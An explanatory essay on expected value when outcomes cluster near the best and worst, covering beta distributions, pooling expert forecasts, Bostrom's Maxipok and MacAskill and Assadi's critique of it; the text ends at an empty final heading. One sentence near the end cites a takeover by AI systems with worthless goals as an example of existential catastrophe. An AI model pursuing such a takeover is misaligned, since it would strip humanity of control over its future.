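# Expected value when outcomes cluster near the best and near the worst, and how to combine expert distributions of that shape

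## What is a two-peaked distribution of outcomes, and when does its shape matter?

A two-peaked (or bimodal) distribution places most of its probability in two separate regions and little between them. Such distributions come up in writing on catastrophic risk, where some philosophers suspect that the long-run future will turn out either close to the best it could be or close to worthless. The most common rule in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, ranks options by expected value, which is the average of an option's possible values, weighted by their probabilities. If these philosophers are right, that average corresponds to a middling future that almost certainly will not happen, but for a large class of decisions this does not make it a poor guide.

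### Distributions, densities and averages

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and the probabilities sum to one. When there are only a few possible outcomes, the distribution can be written as a list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) uses the example of a lottery with a 50% chance of paying $100, a 20% chance of paying $200 and a 30% chance of paying $300. Its expected payoff is 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 + 0.3 × 300 = $180, which is not one of the three prizes.

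When outcomes can fall anywhere on a continuous scale, a density replaces the list. A density is a curve that is higher where probability is more concentrated, and the area under it over a range is the probability of landing in that range. The sum in the expected-value formula becomes an integral. A peak, or mode, is a local high point of the density. People often call the probability in a region its "mass".

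Economists usually work with expected utility rather than expected value. In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Stefánsson calculates it by multiplying the utility of each outcome, a measure of how desirable it is, by its probability and adding the results. Expected utility and expected value rank options the same way for a risk-neutral person, whose utility is proportional to value, so twice the value is exactly twice as desirable. Risk neutrality is a substantive assumption, and claims in this section that depend on it are labelled.

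A mixture is the distribution that results when a first draw selects one of several distributions and a second draw comes from the one selected. Its density is the weighted average of the components' densities, and its mean is the weighted average of their means.

### Three things that go by the name "bimodal"

In discussions of catastrophe the word covers three different situations, and a claim about one of them implies very little about the others.

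In the first, the outcomes themselves cluster at two levels of value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had this case in mind when he wrote that the concept of existential risk (roughly, the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) is most useful if likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad, and less useful if they vary continuously. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) quote this remark in *Beyond Existential Risk* and turn it into a precise thesis, which they call Dichotomy and reject. According to Dichotomy, the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe has a very strongly bimodal distribution, with one cluster at low or near-zero value and another at high positive value, and no action we take can move outcomes outside those clusters. The last clause is a claim about what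 actions can do, which a plot of the distribution cannot show.

In the second situation, one person is unsure how large the risk is. Suppose a forecaster thinks the probability of catastrophe this century is equally likely to be 2% or 60%. Her distribution has two peaks, but it is over probabilities rather than the value of outcomes. Her overall probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 60% = 31%. For a single bet on whether the catastrophe happens, she is in the same position as a colleague who is certain that the risk is 31%.

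That equivalence rests on the reduction of compound lotteries, an axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, two gambles are equally valuable if they give the same overall probabilities to the same outcomes, however many stages each involves. Stefánsson compares a £5,000 prize for three heads in a row on a fair coin with the same prize for drawing the one yellow ball from an urn that also holds seven white ones. Each gamble has a one-in-eight chance of paying out, so someone who obeys the axiom values them equally. Some critics object that the axiom doesn't allow for liking or disliking gambling itself. That objection may have force for roulette, but it seems a weak reason to treat the forecaster and her colleague differently over one bet about a catastrophe.

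The forecaster's uncertainty about the risk also doesn't determine whether outcomes cluster. If she thinks a surviving civilization could achieve anything from 5% to 100% of what is possible, with no level especially likely, then her distribution over value has one peak near zero and a long flat stretch above it. Someone else could be quite sure that the risk is 50% and still have a distribution over value with two peaks, because they believe every future is either worthless or superb.

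The third situation involves several experts. Suppose five put the risk at 2% and five put it at 60%. Each may be certain of their own answer, but a histogram of the answers counts experts, so it is not yet a probability distribution that anyone could act on. To get a probability from the answers, we have to choose how to combine them, and we can average either the probabilities or their log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 2% corresponds to odds of 1 to 49 and log-odds of about −3.9, while 60% corresponds to odds of 3 to 2 and log-odds of about 0.4. Even chances have log-odds of zero. The log-odds scale spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1, so going from 0.1% to 1% covers a distance of about 2.3, as far as going from 50% to 91%. The choice of scale changes the combined estimate, since averaging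 the ten experts' probabilities gives 31% and averaging their log-odds gives about 15%.

Combining two distinct groups does not always produce two peaks. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) showed that the heights of men and women taken together have one peak, although they are the standard classroom example of a bimodal distribution. In the paper's American survey data for people aged 20 to 29, men averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, with standard deviations (the usual measure of spread around the mean) of 2.92 and 2.75 inches. If each sex's heights follow a bell curve, the averages would have to be about 6.1 inches apart for the combined curve to have two peaks, but they are only 5.2 inches apart.

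An equal mixture of two bell curves with the same standard deviation has two peaks if and only if their means differ by more than two standard deviations. A bell curve bends downward within one standard deviation of its mean and upward beyond that. If the means are less than two standard deviations apart, both curves bend downward at the midpoint between the means, so the mixture peaks there. If the means are further apart, both curves bend upward at the midpoint, so the mixture dips there. The dip is slight when the separation is just over two standard deviations. Schilling and colleagues calculate that a dip 36% deep requires a separation of about three standard deviations.

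They also found the opposite error. A photograph from 1914 shows 175 college students lined up by height in two apparent peaks, though all of them were men. A survey of a few dozen or a few hundred experts can mislead in either way, by showing one peak when opinion is really divided or two when it isn't.

### One family of shapes with the same mean

To see why a distribution's shape matters apart from its average, it helps to compare distributions that have the same average but different shapes. We can measure the value of the future on a scale from 0, a future worth nothing, to 1, the best achievable. Including futures worse than nothing would require extending the scale below 0.

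The beta distributions are a convenient family of densities on this scale. In the symmetric case, one positive number a controls the shape, and the density at x is proportional to x^(a−1) × (1−x)^(a−1). When a is below one, both exponents are negative, so the density rises steeply towards both ends and is lowest in the middle. When a equals one, both factors equal one and the distribution is uniform. When a is above one, the density falls to zero at the ends and has a single peak at the centre. The mean is 0.5 in every case by symmetry.

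The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, does change. MathWorld, an online mathematics reference, lists the variance of a beta distribution with parameters α and β as αβ / ((α+β)² (α+β+1)). When both parameters equal a, this is a² / (4a² (2a+1)), or 1 / (4(2a+1)).

| Distribution | Mean | Variance | Mass within 0.1 of each end | Mass between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.208 | about 41% | about 4% |
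| Uniform, or Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.083 | 10% | 20% |
| Beta(10, 10) | 0.5 | 0.012 | about 0.0004% | about 63% |

Under the first distribution, the future has roughly a four in five chance of landing very near one end of the scale or the other, while under the third such an extreme result is almost impossible. As *a* shrinks towards zero, the first distribution approaches a fair coin toss between 0 and 1, and its variance approaches 0.25, the largest possible on this scale.

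Mixing a two-peaked distribution with one that peaks in the middle makes middling outcomes more likely. A person who gives equal credence to Beta(0.1, 0.1) and Beta(10, 10) puts about 20% of the probability within 0.1 of each end and about a third between 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is still 0.5, but the distribution is no longer two-peaked. MacAskill and Assadi make the same observation about anyone who is unsure whether Dichotomy is true, though they grant that this alone doesn't settle the matter, because the stakes might be much higher if Dichotomy is true than if it is false.

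Whether a distribution has two peaks can also depend on the axis. Beta(0.1, 0.1) has two peaks when plotted against x, but only one when plotted against ln(x/(1−x)), the transformation that produces log-odds. The new density is proportional to x^0.1 × (1−x)^0.1, which is highest at x = 0.5 and falls on both sides. The distribution still represents the same beliefs, but it loses its peaks at the ends because the new axis stretches those crowded regions over an infinite length.

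The forum post *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* (OscarD, 2024) sketches three possible distributions of the future's value on an axis that behaves like a logarithm for large values but also accommodates negative ones. Such an axis is practical when values range over many orders of magnitude. But expected value averages value itself, not its logarithm, so readers can't judge the mean, or the clustering that matters for it, by eye from such a drawing.

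### Why shape alone changes nothing for a risk-neutral chooser

Suppose a chooser must pick one of several options, and the distribution of value for each is already settled. A risk-neutral chooser compares only the means of these distributions, so two options with the same mean tie, however else they differ. Such a chooser is indifferent among the three distributions in the table, but would prefer a guaranteed 0.51 to any of them and any of them to a guaranteed 0.49.

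A less comfortable case is a gamble with a 51% chance of the best possible future and a 49% chance of a worthless one. Its mean is 0.51, so a risk-neutral chooser prefers it to Beta(10, 10), which has a mean of 0.5 and practically guarantees a middling result. Many people will balk at that. Their reluctance may well be reasonable, but it is an objection to risk neutrality and doesn't show that the distance between the outcomes makes the expected value wrong.

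The mean of a two-peaked distribution can likewise be used to rank options, even when outcomes near it are unlikely. Under Beta(0.1, 0.1), the density is lowest at the mean, so 0.5 would be a terrible forecast. For ranking options, though, it is no worse than the lottery's expected value of $180, an amount the lottery never pays.

However, requiring the distributions to be already settled excludes many cases. A distribution of possible futures describes the starting point, and an action changes it. OscarD matched each of his three shapes to a priority: very bad futures if they are fairly likely, preventing extinction if the future will be either short or moderately good, and the best futures if good ones vary enormously in value. Nathan Barnard replied that the case for working on a catastrophic risk depends on how far work can reduce it, and that a high risk is not a reason in itself. He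 was right to separate the size of a risk from how far work can reduce it. Moving one percentage point of probability from 0 to 1 on the value scale adds 0.01 to the expected value, and moving it from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.001, whatever the shape of the original distribution.

Shape can still matter in four ways. First, if outcomes can fall only in two narrow clusters whatever we do, then almost all an action can do is shift probability from one cluster to the other. This is the reasoning behind Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Second, someone who dislikes risk will prefer Beta(10, 10) to Beta(0.1, 0.1) even though their means are equal. Third, when the same danger recurs, or when evidence about its size can arrive before the next decision, someone unsure whether the probability is low or high is no longer in the same position as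 someone sure of the average, because each period survived is some evidence that the true risk is low. Fourth, when the two peaks come from disagreeing experts, the rule for combining their views can change the mean itself, as it did with the 31% and the 15% above.

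## When does maximizing expected value reduce to maximizing the chance of a good outcome?

If every future were worth either 0 or 1, an option's expected value would equal its probability of the good outcome. Any other pair of values would rank the options the same way. If the worse value is L, the better value is H, and the better outcome has probability p, the expected value is L + p(H − L). This rises with p, so a risk-neutral chooser could pick the option with the highest p.

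Hardly anyone believes that the future has exactly two possible values. Philosophers have disputed, mostly in connection with Maxipok, how closely the real possibilities must resemble this two-value case before maximizing the probability of a good outcome can replace calculating expected value in full.

### Beckstead's challenge and Bostrom's reply

MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* traces Maxipok to an argument about the size of the future. In 2003, Bostrom argued that risk-neutral utilitarians who want the greatest total wellbeing should prioritize minimizing existential risk above everything else. He later extended the claim to anyone acting out of impersonal concern and proposed Maxipok as a rule of thumb: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any future that avoids existential catastrophe.

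In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead accepted that the far future matters most but rejected the inference that we should therefore focus on existential risk. Extinction would be a far bigger loss than a slight worsening of social norms, but the best use of effort also depends on how much work a problem already receives and how much further work would help. Beckstead proposed the broader category of trajectory changes, which are lasting changes in the way civilization develops. Preventing extinction would be an extreme example. The framing of the US Constitution was a smaller one, since its framers could easily have written a different document and later generations have found it hard to alter. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, quote his thesis that what matters most is doing what is best, in expectation, for "the general trajectory along which our descendants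 develop".

Bostrom replied by email that one can always make a principle safer by weakening it, until it becomes "do what is best", which is correct but unhelpful. He also pointed out that existential risk already covers many trajectory changes, because getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state counts as an existential catastrophe. He then gave the condition described earlier, that likely scenarios fall into two distinct categories, and conceded that without it a more complicated calculation would be necessary. He expected something closer to the two-category case because extinction is more or less all-or-nothing and many sufficiently good civilizations might approach the best track over time.

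Beckstead agreed that this kind of convergence was the key question. He added that without high confidence in it, the size of the future alone could not show that reducing existential risk is better than other trajectory changes. By the end of the exchange, the two men largely agreed on what would justify Maxipok but disagreed about whether those conditions hold. Both assumed that two distinct categories of outcome would be enough to justify it. That assumption stayed informal until MacAskill and Assadi tried to state it exactly.

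### Splitting an action's value in two

MacAskill and Assadi compare each action with a baseline, which they take to be wasting the time or money under one's control. Write x for the action and b for the baseline. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if we take the action, and Pb is the same probability under the baseline. Kx is the expected value of the future if we take the action and no catastrophe occurs, and Kb is the corresponding value for the baseline. ΔEV is the amount by which the action raises expected value above the baseline. Then:

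ΔEV = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

If we count a catastrophe as worth zero, the action's expected value is PxKx and the baseline's is PbKb, so the difference is PxKx − PbKb. Subtracting and adding PxKb gives the two terms above. The first is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

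The formula has only two terms because it counts every catastrophe as zero. If we instead let Dx and Db be the expected value of the future given catastrophe, under the action and the baseline, the first term becomes (Px − Pb)(Kb − Db). The formula also gains a third term, (1 − Px)(Dx − Db), which is the benefit of making catastrophes less bad. We can ignore this benefit if all catastrophes are about equally bad, but not if some are far worse than nothing.

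MacAskill's essay *Better Futures*, published by Forethought, uses the same two factors under different names. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if we do. MacAskill's own views are close to a survival chance above 80% and a surviving future less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. With exactly 80% and 10%, expected value is 0.08 on a scale where the best future is worth 1. Eliminating all of the remaining risk would raise it to 0.10, and so would raising the value of a surviving future from 0.10 to 0.125. These figures show how much room each factor has for improvement, but not how much improvement anyone can actually achieve.

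MacAskill and Assadi restate Maxipok as the claim that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best on overall impact is close to near-best on existential impact. For example, "near-best" could mean achieving 90% of the maximum possible impact, and "close to near-best" could mean 88%. The wording resembles the central thesis of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), which is that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future.

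Dichotomy, the claim that futures fall into two clusters whatever we do, is meant to justify this restated Maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi recognise that Maxipok does not follow from Dichotomy alone, so they add two assumptions, which they call fairly innocuous and leave unchallenged. The first is that we can meaningfully change the total probability of the catastrophe cluster. The second is that any gain from moving outcomes within a cluster is very small compared with the difference in value between the clusters. They reason that trajectory impact can then make very little difference, so a near-best action must get nearly all its value from existential impact.

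### A world government that lowers the risk

In their main example against Maxipok, small terrorist groups in the future could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Doing so would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilization 5% less valuable at every future time.

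If we set Kb, the value of the surviving future without a world government, to 1 and ignore all other risks, then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1 and Kx is 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, so forming the government changes expected value by −0.04. Someone following Maxipok would form it anyway, because it raises the probability of an OK outcome. MacAskill and Assadi describe this as "saving the world in a way that makes it worse" in *Against Maxipok*, a shorter summary of the paper.

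The break-even loss is 1%. Kx is then 0.99, and a guaranteed future worth 0.99 has the same expected value as a 99% chance of a future worth 1. This result doesn't depend on setting Kb to 1, because the loss is proportional. If civilization without the government would achieve only 0.3 of the best possible value, both impacts are multiplied by 0.3, so their ranking stays the same.

The break-even loss depends on the initial level of risk. It equals (Px − Pb)/Px, the gain in survival probability divided by the new survival probability. Raising the chance of survival from 99% to 100% justifies a loss of up to 1%, while raising it from 50% to 51% justifies nearly 2%, and from 10% to 11% about 9%. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely should therefore accept a larger loss in the quality of the future for the same one-point reduction in risk.

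The example depends on a loss that is lasting but not drastic. If the world government made civilization 95% less valuable forever, creating it would presumably be an existential catastrophe, and a follower of Maxipok would oppose it too. Maxipok therefore gives the wrong answer when the permanent loss is above the 1% break-even point but too small to count as drastic. A defender of Maxipok has to argue either that such losses are rare or that they do not last.

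### The same shift under a continuous spread

Suppose the value of the future is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and we call any value below a threshold t a catastrophe. The average outcome is t/2 below the threshold and (1 + t)/2 above it. These averages differ by 1/2 for any t, so moving a small probability e from the average outcome below the threshold to the average outcome above it raises expected value by e/2. If the only possible outcomes were 0 and 1, the same shift would raise expected value by e.

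However, an action need not move probability from the average outcome below the threshold to the average outcome above it. It might only lift futures from just below the threshold to just above it, or improve futures that were already above it. The table compares four actions that each move 0.01 of probability, with the threshold at 0.5.

| Starting distribution | Where the action moves 0.01 of probability | Rise in the chance of exceeding 0.5 | Rise in expected value |
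|---|---|---|---|
| Two points, 0 and 1 | from 0 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Uniform | from 0.25 to 0.75, the two averages | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Uniform | from about 0.49 to about 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Uniform | from about 0.51 to about 0.99 | 0 | 0.0048 |

Someone maximizing the chance of exceeding 0.5 would treat the second and third actions as equally good and the fourth as worthless, even though the fourth adds 24 times as much expected value as the third.

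The third action's existential impact is 0.01 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.005, the same as the second action's. But the futures it moves across the threshold were among the best of those below and become among the worst of those above, so the average value falls on both sides. With the extra term for catastrophes included, these falls each subtract 0.0024, which leaves a total gain of 0.0002. Nearly all the apparent existential impact cancels out, even though the action made no future worse.

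A uniform distribution also has no natural gap for the threshold, so where to put it depends on the definition of catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers definitions based on extinction, actual loss of value, and loss of expected value. She notes that analysts worry at least as much about similarly bad outcomes that don't involve extinction. If outcomes fall into two narrow clusters, any threshold between them gives the same P. If outcomes are spread continuously, each definition can give a different P and a different division between existential and trajectory impact, although the total ΔEV of any action stays the same.

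### How narrow must the clusters be?

A good test of Maxipok is whether it follows when outcomes cluster near the best and near the worst. A uniform distribution is a weaker test, because nobody would defend Maxipok on that basis.

Suppose the lower cluster lies at 0 and the upper one runs from 0.9 to 1, with an average of 0.95. The probability of landing in the upper cluster is 0.8, and no available action can raise it by more than 0.001. An action that raises it by that much has an existential impact of 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.00095. A different action leaves the probability alone and keeps every outcome in its cluster, but raises the average of the upper cluster from 0.95 to 0.96. Its trajectory impact is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, more than eight times as large.

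A cluster 0.1 wide may be too wide for the differences within it to count as "very small". But even if the cluster ran only from 0.99 to 1, raising its average from 0.995 to 1 would add 0.004 to expected value, about four times the largest available existential impact. MacAskill and Assadi's second assumption compares the width of a cluster with the distance between clusters, but an action can only change the probability of ending up in one cluster rather than the other. Its existential impact is the distance multiplied by that change in probability. Since the distance is about 1, a change of one in a thousand has an impact of about 0.001.

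Their illustrative percentages let us calculate how small trajectory impacts would have to be. Let E be the largest existential impact of any available action, and suppose every action's trajectory impact lies between −T and T. The action with existential impact E has an overall impact of at least E − T, so a near-best action must have an overall impact of at least 0.9(E − T). At most T of this can come from trajectory impact, so the near-best action's existential impact must be at least 0.9E − 1.9T. To guarantee that this is at least 0.88E, T must be no more than about 1% of E. If E is 0.001, T must be no more than about 0.00001, which means that no available action could change the value of a surviving future by more than about one hundred-thousandth of the best possible value.

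This does not show that trajectory changes are better than reducing existential risk. Raising the upper cluster's average by 0.01 might be much harder than lowering the risk by 0.001. Moving 0.001 of probability from the bottom of the wide upper cluster to its top gains only 0.0001, about a tenth of what the same probability gains by moving out of the lower cluster. If the same effort could shift equal amounts of probability in either place, reducing existential risk would be much better. A defender of Maxipok could make that assumption about what effort can achieve, but it doesn't follow from outcomes forming two clusters.

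The first assumption, that we can "meaningfully" change the probability of catastrophe, could perhaps mean that we can change it by enough to outweigh every achievable change within the upper cluster. The restated Maxipok covers only the highest-stakes decisions, and in some of those the probability may move by much more than 0.001. The inference is valid on this reading, but the assumption then contains most of what a defender of Maxipok needs to prove. As written, the two assumptions seem too weak to support the inference. This strengthens MacAskill and Assadi's case against Maxipok, because someone could accept Dichotomy and still reject the rule.

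Maximizing expected value can also reduce to maximizing a probability even when outcomes don't cluster. If no available action can change K, trajectory impact is zero. A person might believe that no action can change K because she expects the effects of everything short of extinction to fade over the long run, a view MacAskill and Assadi call persistence skepticism. She should then maximize the probability that civilization survives, even if the values of surviving futures are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

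MacAskill and Assadi point out that persistence skepticism leads to a narrower rule than Maxipok, since existential catastrophes include more than extinction. The narrower rule would give no priority to AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), because AI systems that displaced humanity would still carry on a civilization of human origin, even if humans died out. MacAskill and Assadi reject persistence skepticism anyway. They think this century is at least as likely to bring lock-in as extinction, where lock-in means that values, institutions or the distribution of power become practically permanent.

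### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

The restated Maxipok may be stronger than Bostrom intended. On the Effective Altruism Forum (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*), Cotton-Barratt objects that calling Maxipok false is a "type error". He considers it a heuristic, which will sometimes give the wrong answer, and thinks it should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics the same people might reasonably have adopted.

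On this view, the world-government case doesn't refute Maxipok, just as one badly chosen move doesn't refute a chess player's rule about protecting the king. Cotton-Barratt accepts that the full paper is open about substituting a precise claim for the original principle, but he doubts that he would have endorsed the precise claim even when he broadly accepted Maxipok. A single high-stakes counterexample is enough to defeat a universal claim about near-best actions, but to abandon the heuristic, he would want practical guidance for finding better options. MacAskill and Assadi do offer suggestions, such as requiring major treaties to come up for reauthorization and temporarily banning space settlement. Cotton-Barratt objects that they don't argue that pursuing these would do better in expectation than following Maxipok.

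He also thinks that a heuristic needs only a weaker form of Dichotomy. He suggests that most of the things that could lock in and predictably move us away from the best outcomes would leave the world less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been, and so would themselves count as existential catastrophes. He stresses "most" and allows exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilization that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

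In the world-government example, this would mean that few lock-ins cause a loss between 1% and 90%. If he is right, the practical disagreement shrinks, because a follower of Maxipok would already be working to prevent most bad lock-ins. MacAskill's figure of 10% for the value of a surviving future also becomes ambiguous. It could mean that every surviving future achieves about a tenth of what is possible, or that one in ten is superb and the others are nearly worthless. In the second case, making superb futures more likely is a trajectory change if the nearly worthless ones count as survival, and a reduction in existential risk if they count as catastrophes.

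Cotton-Barratt is right that one counterexample is not enough to reject a rule of thumb. But how often a rule gives good answers is an incomplete test, because errors differ in size. Suppose Maxipok does better than another rule by 0.001 in each of nine decisions, and the tenth is the world-government case, where it does worse by 0.04. Over all ten decisions Maxipok does worse by 0.031, so someone choosing between the rules on expected value would prefer the other one.

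Simple rules have advantages that this sum leaves out. Another commenter on the forum observed that rival powers might agree not to end the world but find it much harder to agree on which values or decision procedures to make permanent. Maxipok isn't the only simple rule, though. *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes* argued in March 2025 that roughly optimal futures come from a good reflective process steering events, and that there is something of a race to establish one before a bad process takes over. Someone guided by that idea would at least count the loss of moral diversity against the world government, whereas a follower of Maxipok would ignore that loss.

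Neither MacAskill nor Assadi appears to have answered the heuristic objection directly. In a later forum comment, MacAskill estimated a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will prevent Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He estimated a more than 50% chance that an event by then will meaningfully affect the long-term value of Earth-originating civilization, though lower if the effect must also be predictable. These estimates give a reason to look beyond extinction, but they do little to show that Maxipok is a poor heuristic. Many events of the second kind, such as a takeover by AI systems with worthless goals, would be existential catastrophes in Bostrom's sense, so a follower of Maxipok would try to prevent them too.

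## Do possible futures really cluster near the best and near the worst?

Extinction alone produces a lower cluster, since all futures that contain nobody are worth about the same. The dispute is about the futures in which civilization survives. Outcomes form two clusters only if nearly all of these futures end up either almost worthless or close to one high level of value. That could happen because surviving societies converge, because value has a low upper limit, or because the best use of resources is so good that everything else is worth little by comparison. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi examine all three arguments and accept none.

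### Would surviving societies converge?

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations might approach the best track over time, but he gave no threshold. MacAskill and Assadi take him to mean that any civilization good enough to achieve, say, 1% of possible value will go on to achieve 90%. They compare this to gravity, where a passing object either escapes a planet or gets pulled in.

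Convergence on a mediocre society would also produce two clusters. If cultural competition made all surviving civilizations alike, the upper cluster would be at whatever value that kind of civilization has.

Their counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. Society then depends on the dictator's preferences, with no competition from rivals to constrain them. It would converge on the best form only if the dictator discovered what is good and then pursued it. But the dictator might discover it and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Even without a dictator, people could get ethics wrong, ignore it, or be constrained by earlier decisions.

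A more careful argument for convergence starts from how people spend money as they get richer. Suppose a person's utility is f(x) + g(y), where x is her spending on herself and y is her spending on moral causes. The function f flattens as x grows, while g is a straight line. Economists call such preferences quasilinear. If f(x) is ln x and g(y) is y/1,000, she cares only weakly about moral causes and spends her first 1,000 units of wealth on herself. She gives anything beyond that to moral causes, because it adds more to her utility there. With 2,000 units she gives away half, and with a million she gives away 99.9%. If future people are immensely rich, almost all resources might therefore go to moral causes, even if nobody is especially altruistic.

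MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires don't flatten, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies as others collect stamps. Other desires flatten for each person but not for the group. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive has no use for more wealth once she is, but many people with that desire will compete without limit. Moral spending can also be mistaken, such as building endless temples to a favoured god. The argument is a reason to expect that most resources will go to desires that don't flatten, but not that those desires will be for what is good.

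A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed a different reason futures might be similar. People who want to do whatever is in fact good, rather than specifically to help chickens or cows, have a reason to pool their evidence about ethics. The commenter cited agreement theorems, which show that rational people who share the same starting beliefs and know each other's current opinions cannot go on disagreeing. Futures shaped by such people might then resemble one another, whether or not their shared view was correct. But these conditions are demanding. Two people with different starting beliefs about ethics could exchange everything they know and still disagree, and the argument doesn't apply to people who care more about something other than doing good.

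### Does value have a low ceiling?

If a very good future is already about as good as a future can be, most surviving civilizations might get close to the best possible outcome without converging on anything. Bounded total utilitarianism is a view of this kind. It adds up everyone's wellbeing and then applies a function that always rises but never passes a fixed limit: V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ), where vᵢ is the wellbeing of person i. One such function is tanh, which rises almost linearly from zero and then levels off at 1. Since tanh(3) is 0.995, a civilization with three times some reference amount of wellbeing achieves 99.5% of the maximum, and one a billion times larger could add only the remaining 0.5%.

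The idea has intuitive appeal. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at a time, all wonderfully happy and free, on an Earth without war or environmental destruction. They admit that, intuitively, no better future would be worth giving up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of reaching it and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction.

But the ceiling has to fall within a fairly small range. It must be low enough for most surviving civilizations to get near it, yet high enough that the present world isn't near it already. If the present world were near it, survival would add little further value, and the long-term future would lose its special importance.

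A ceiling on the value of the whole universe may also have little effect in practice. If the universe contains many alien civilizations, humanity's contribution covers only a tiny stretch of the curve relating all civilizations' contributions to total value, and a tiny stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight. Doubling humanity's contribution would then almost exactly double the change in value, as if there were no ceiling.

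*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) considers a ceiling on the difference humanity makes, which avoids this problem. Whether such a ceiling makes good futures easy to reach depends on how the view combines goods and bads. Suppose it limits total goods and total bads separately and symmetrically. If a common-sense utopia around one star gets at least halfway to the limit on goods, then one star system of comparable suffering gets at least halfway to the limit on bads. A civilization that filled all of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach, but devoted one to suffering, would lose about half or more of its achievable value. A near-best future would again be very hard to reach, because it must contain practically nothing bad.

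If the view instead subtracts bads from goods before applying the limit, a great future becomes easy to reach. But then a future with a million galaxies of suffering, exactly offset by a million galaxies of flourishing, would count as no better than extinction, and adding one common-sense utopia would make it a great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this hard to believe. This version of the view would also best support clustering, because a small surplus of goods brings the total most of the way to the upper limit.

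### Is the best use of resources far better than nearly all others?

The third argument needs neither convergence nor a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If only pleasure matters, valorium might be the physical system that generates the most pleasure per joule of energy. A civilization either produces valorium on a vast scale or ends up, by comparison, with almost nothing. They call the premise behind this "extremity of the best" and define it with three distributions:

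- D is the distribution over how efficiently future uses of resources produce value, given present evidence and assuming no early extinction.
- D* keeps only the uses in D with positive value, and drops any use at least 90% as efficient as D's 99.9th percentile.
- D° keeps only the uses at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient use in D.

Extremity of the best is true if the average of D* is less than a thousandth of the average of D°.

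This condition is strict, because a few fairly good uses can raise an average. Suppose the best uses have slightly more than 0.1% of the probability in D, so that the cut-off for D* is not far below them. If one in 500 of the uses in D* were half as efficient as the best, these alone would raise its average to a thousandth of the best, and the claim would be false.

The claim has to be judged by how future civilizations are likely to use resources, and the likely uses are a minute fraction of the possible ones. Even if almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, that does not establish the claim. MacAskill and Assadi point out that almost all possible arrangements of matter are not working cars either, yet General Motors makes cars.

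Human experience gives mixed evidence about these likely uses. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss before his epileptic seizures were worth ten years of life. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus (the Weber–Fechner law), and there is some sign that pleasure does too, which would make extreme pleasures rarer. Both patterns can hold if intensity levels off within each kind of experience but differs enormously between kinds. For example, holding a newborn could be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream, even if holding twins is less than twice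 as good as holding one baby.

MacAskill and Assadi also propose a choice between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of one's life and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and otherwise ten neutral years. Most readers will probably take the guarantee, which suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known. But human intuitions may be a poor guide to other minds. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but can't gain anything comparable so quickly, so natural selection favored extreme pain more strongly than extreme pleasure. Minds with a different history might be capable of pleasure as intense as the worst human suffering.

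Other theories of wellbeing make the comparison even harder. If knowledge or the appreciation of beauty is good in itself, it is unclear how anyone could tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic, which seems right because little of this evidence bears on a factor of a thousand.

### A narrow target, and whether anyone aims at it

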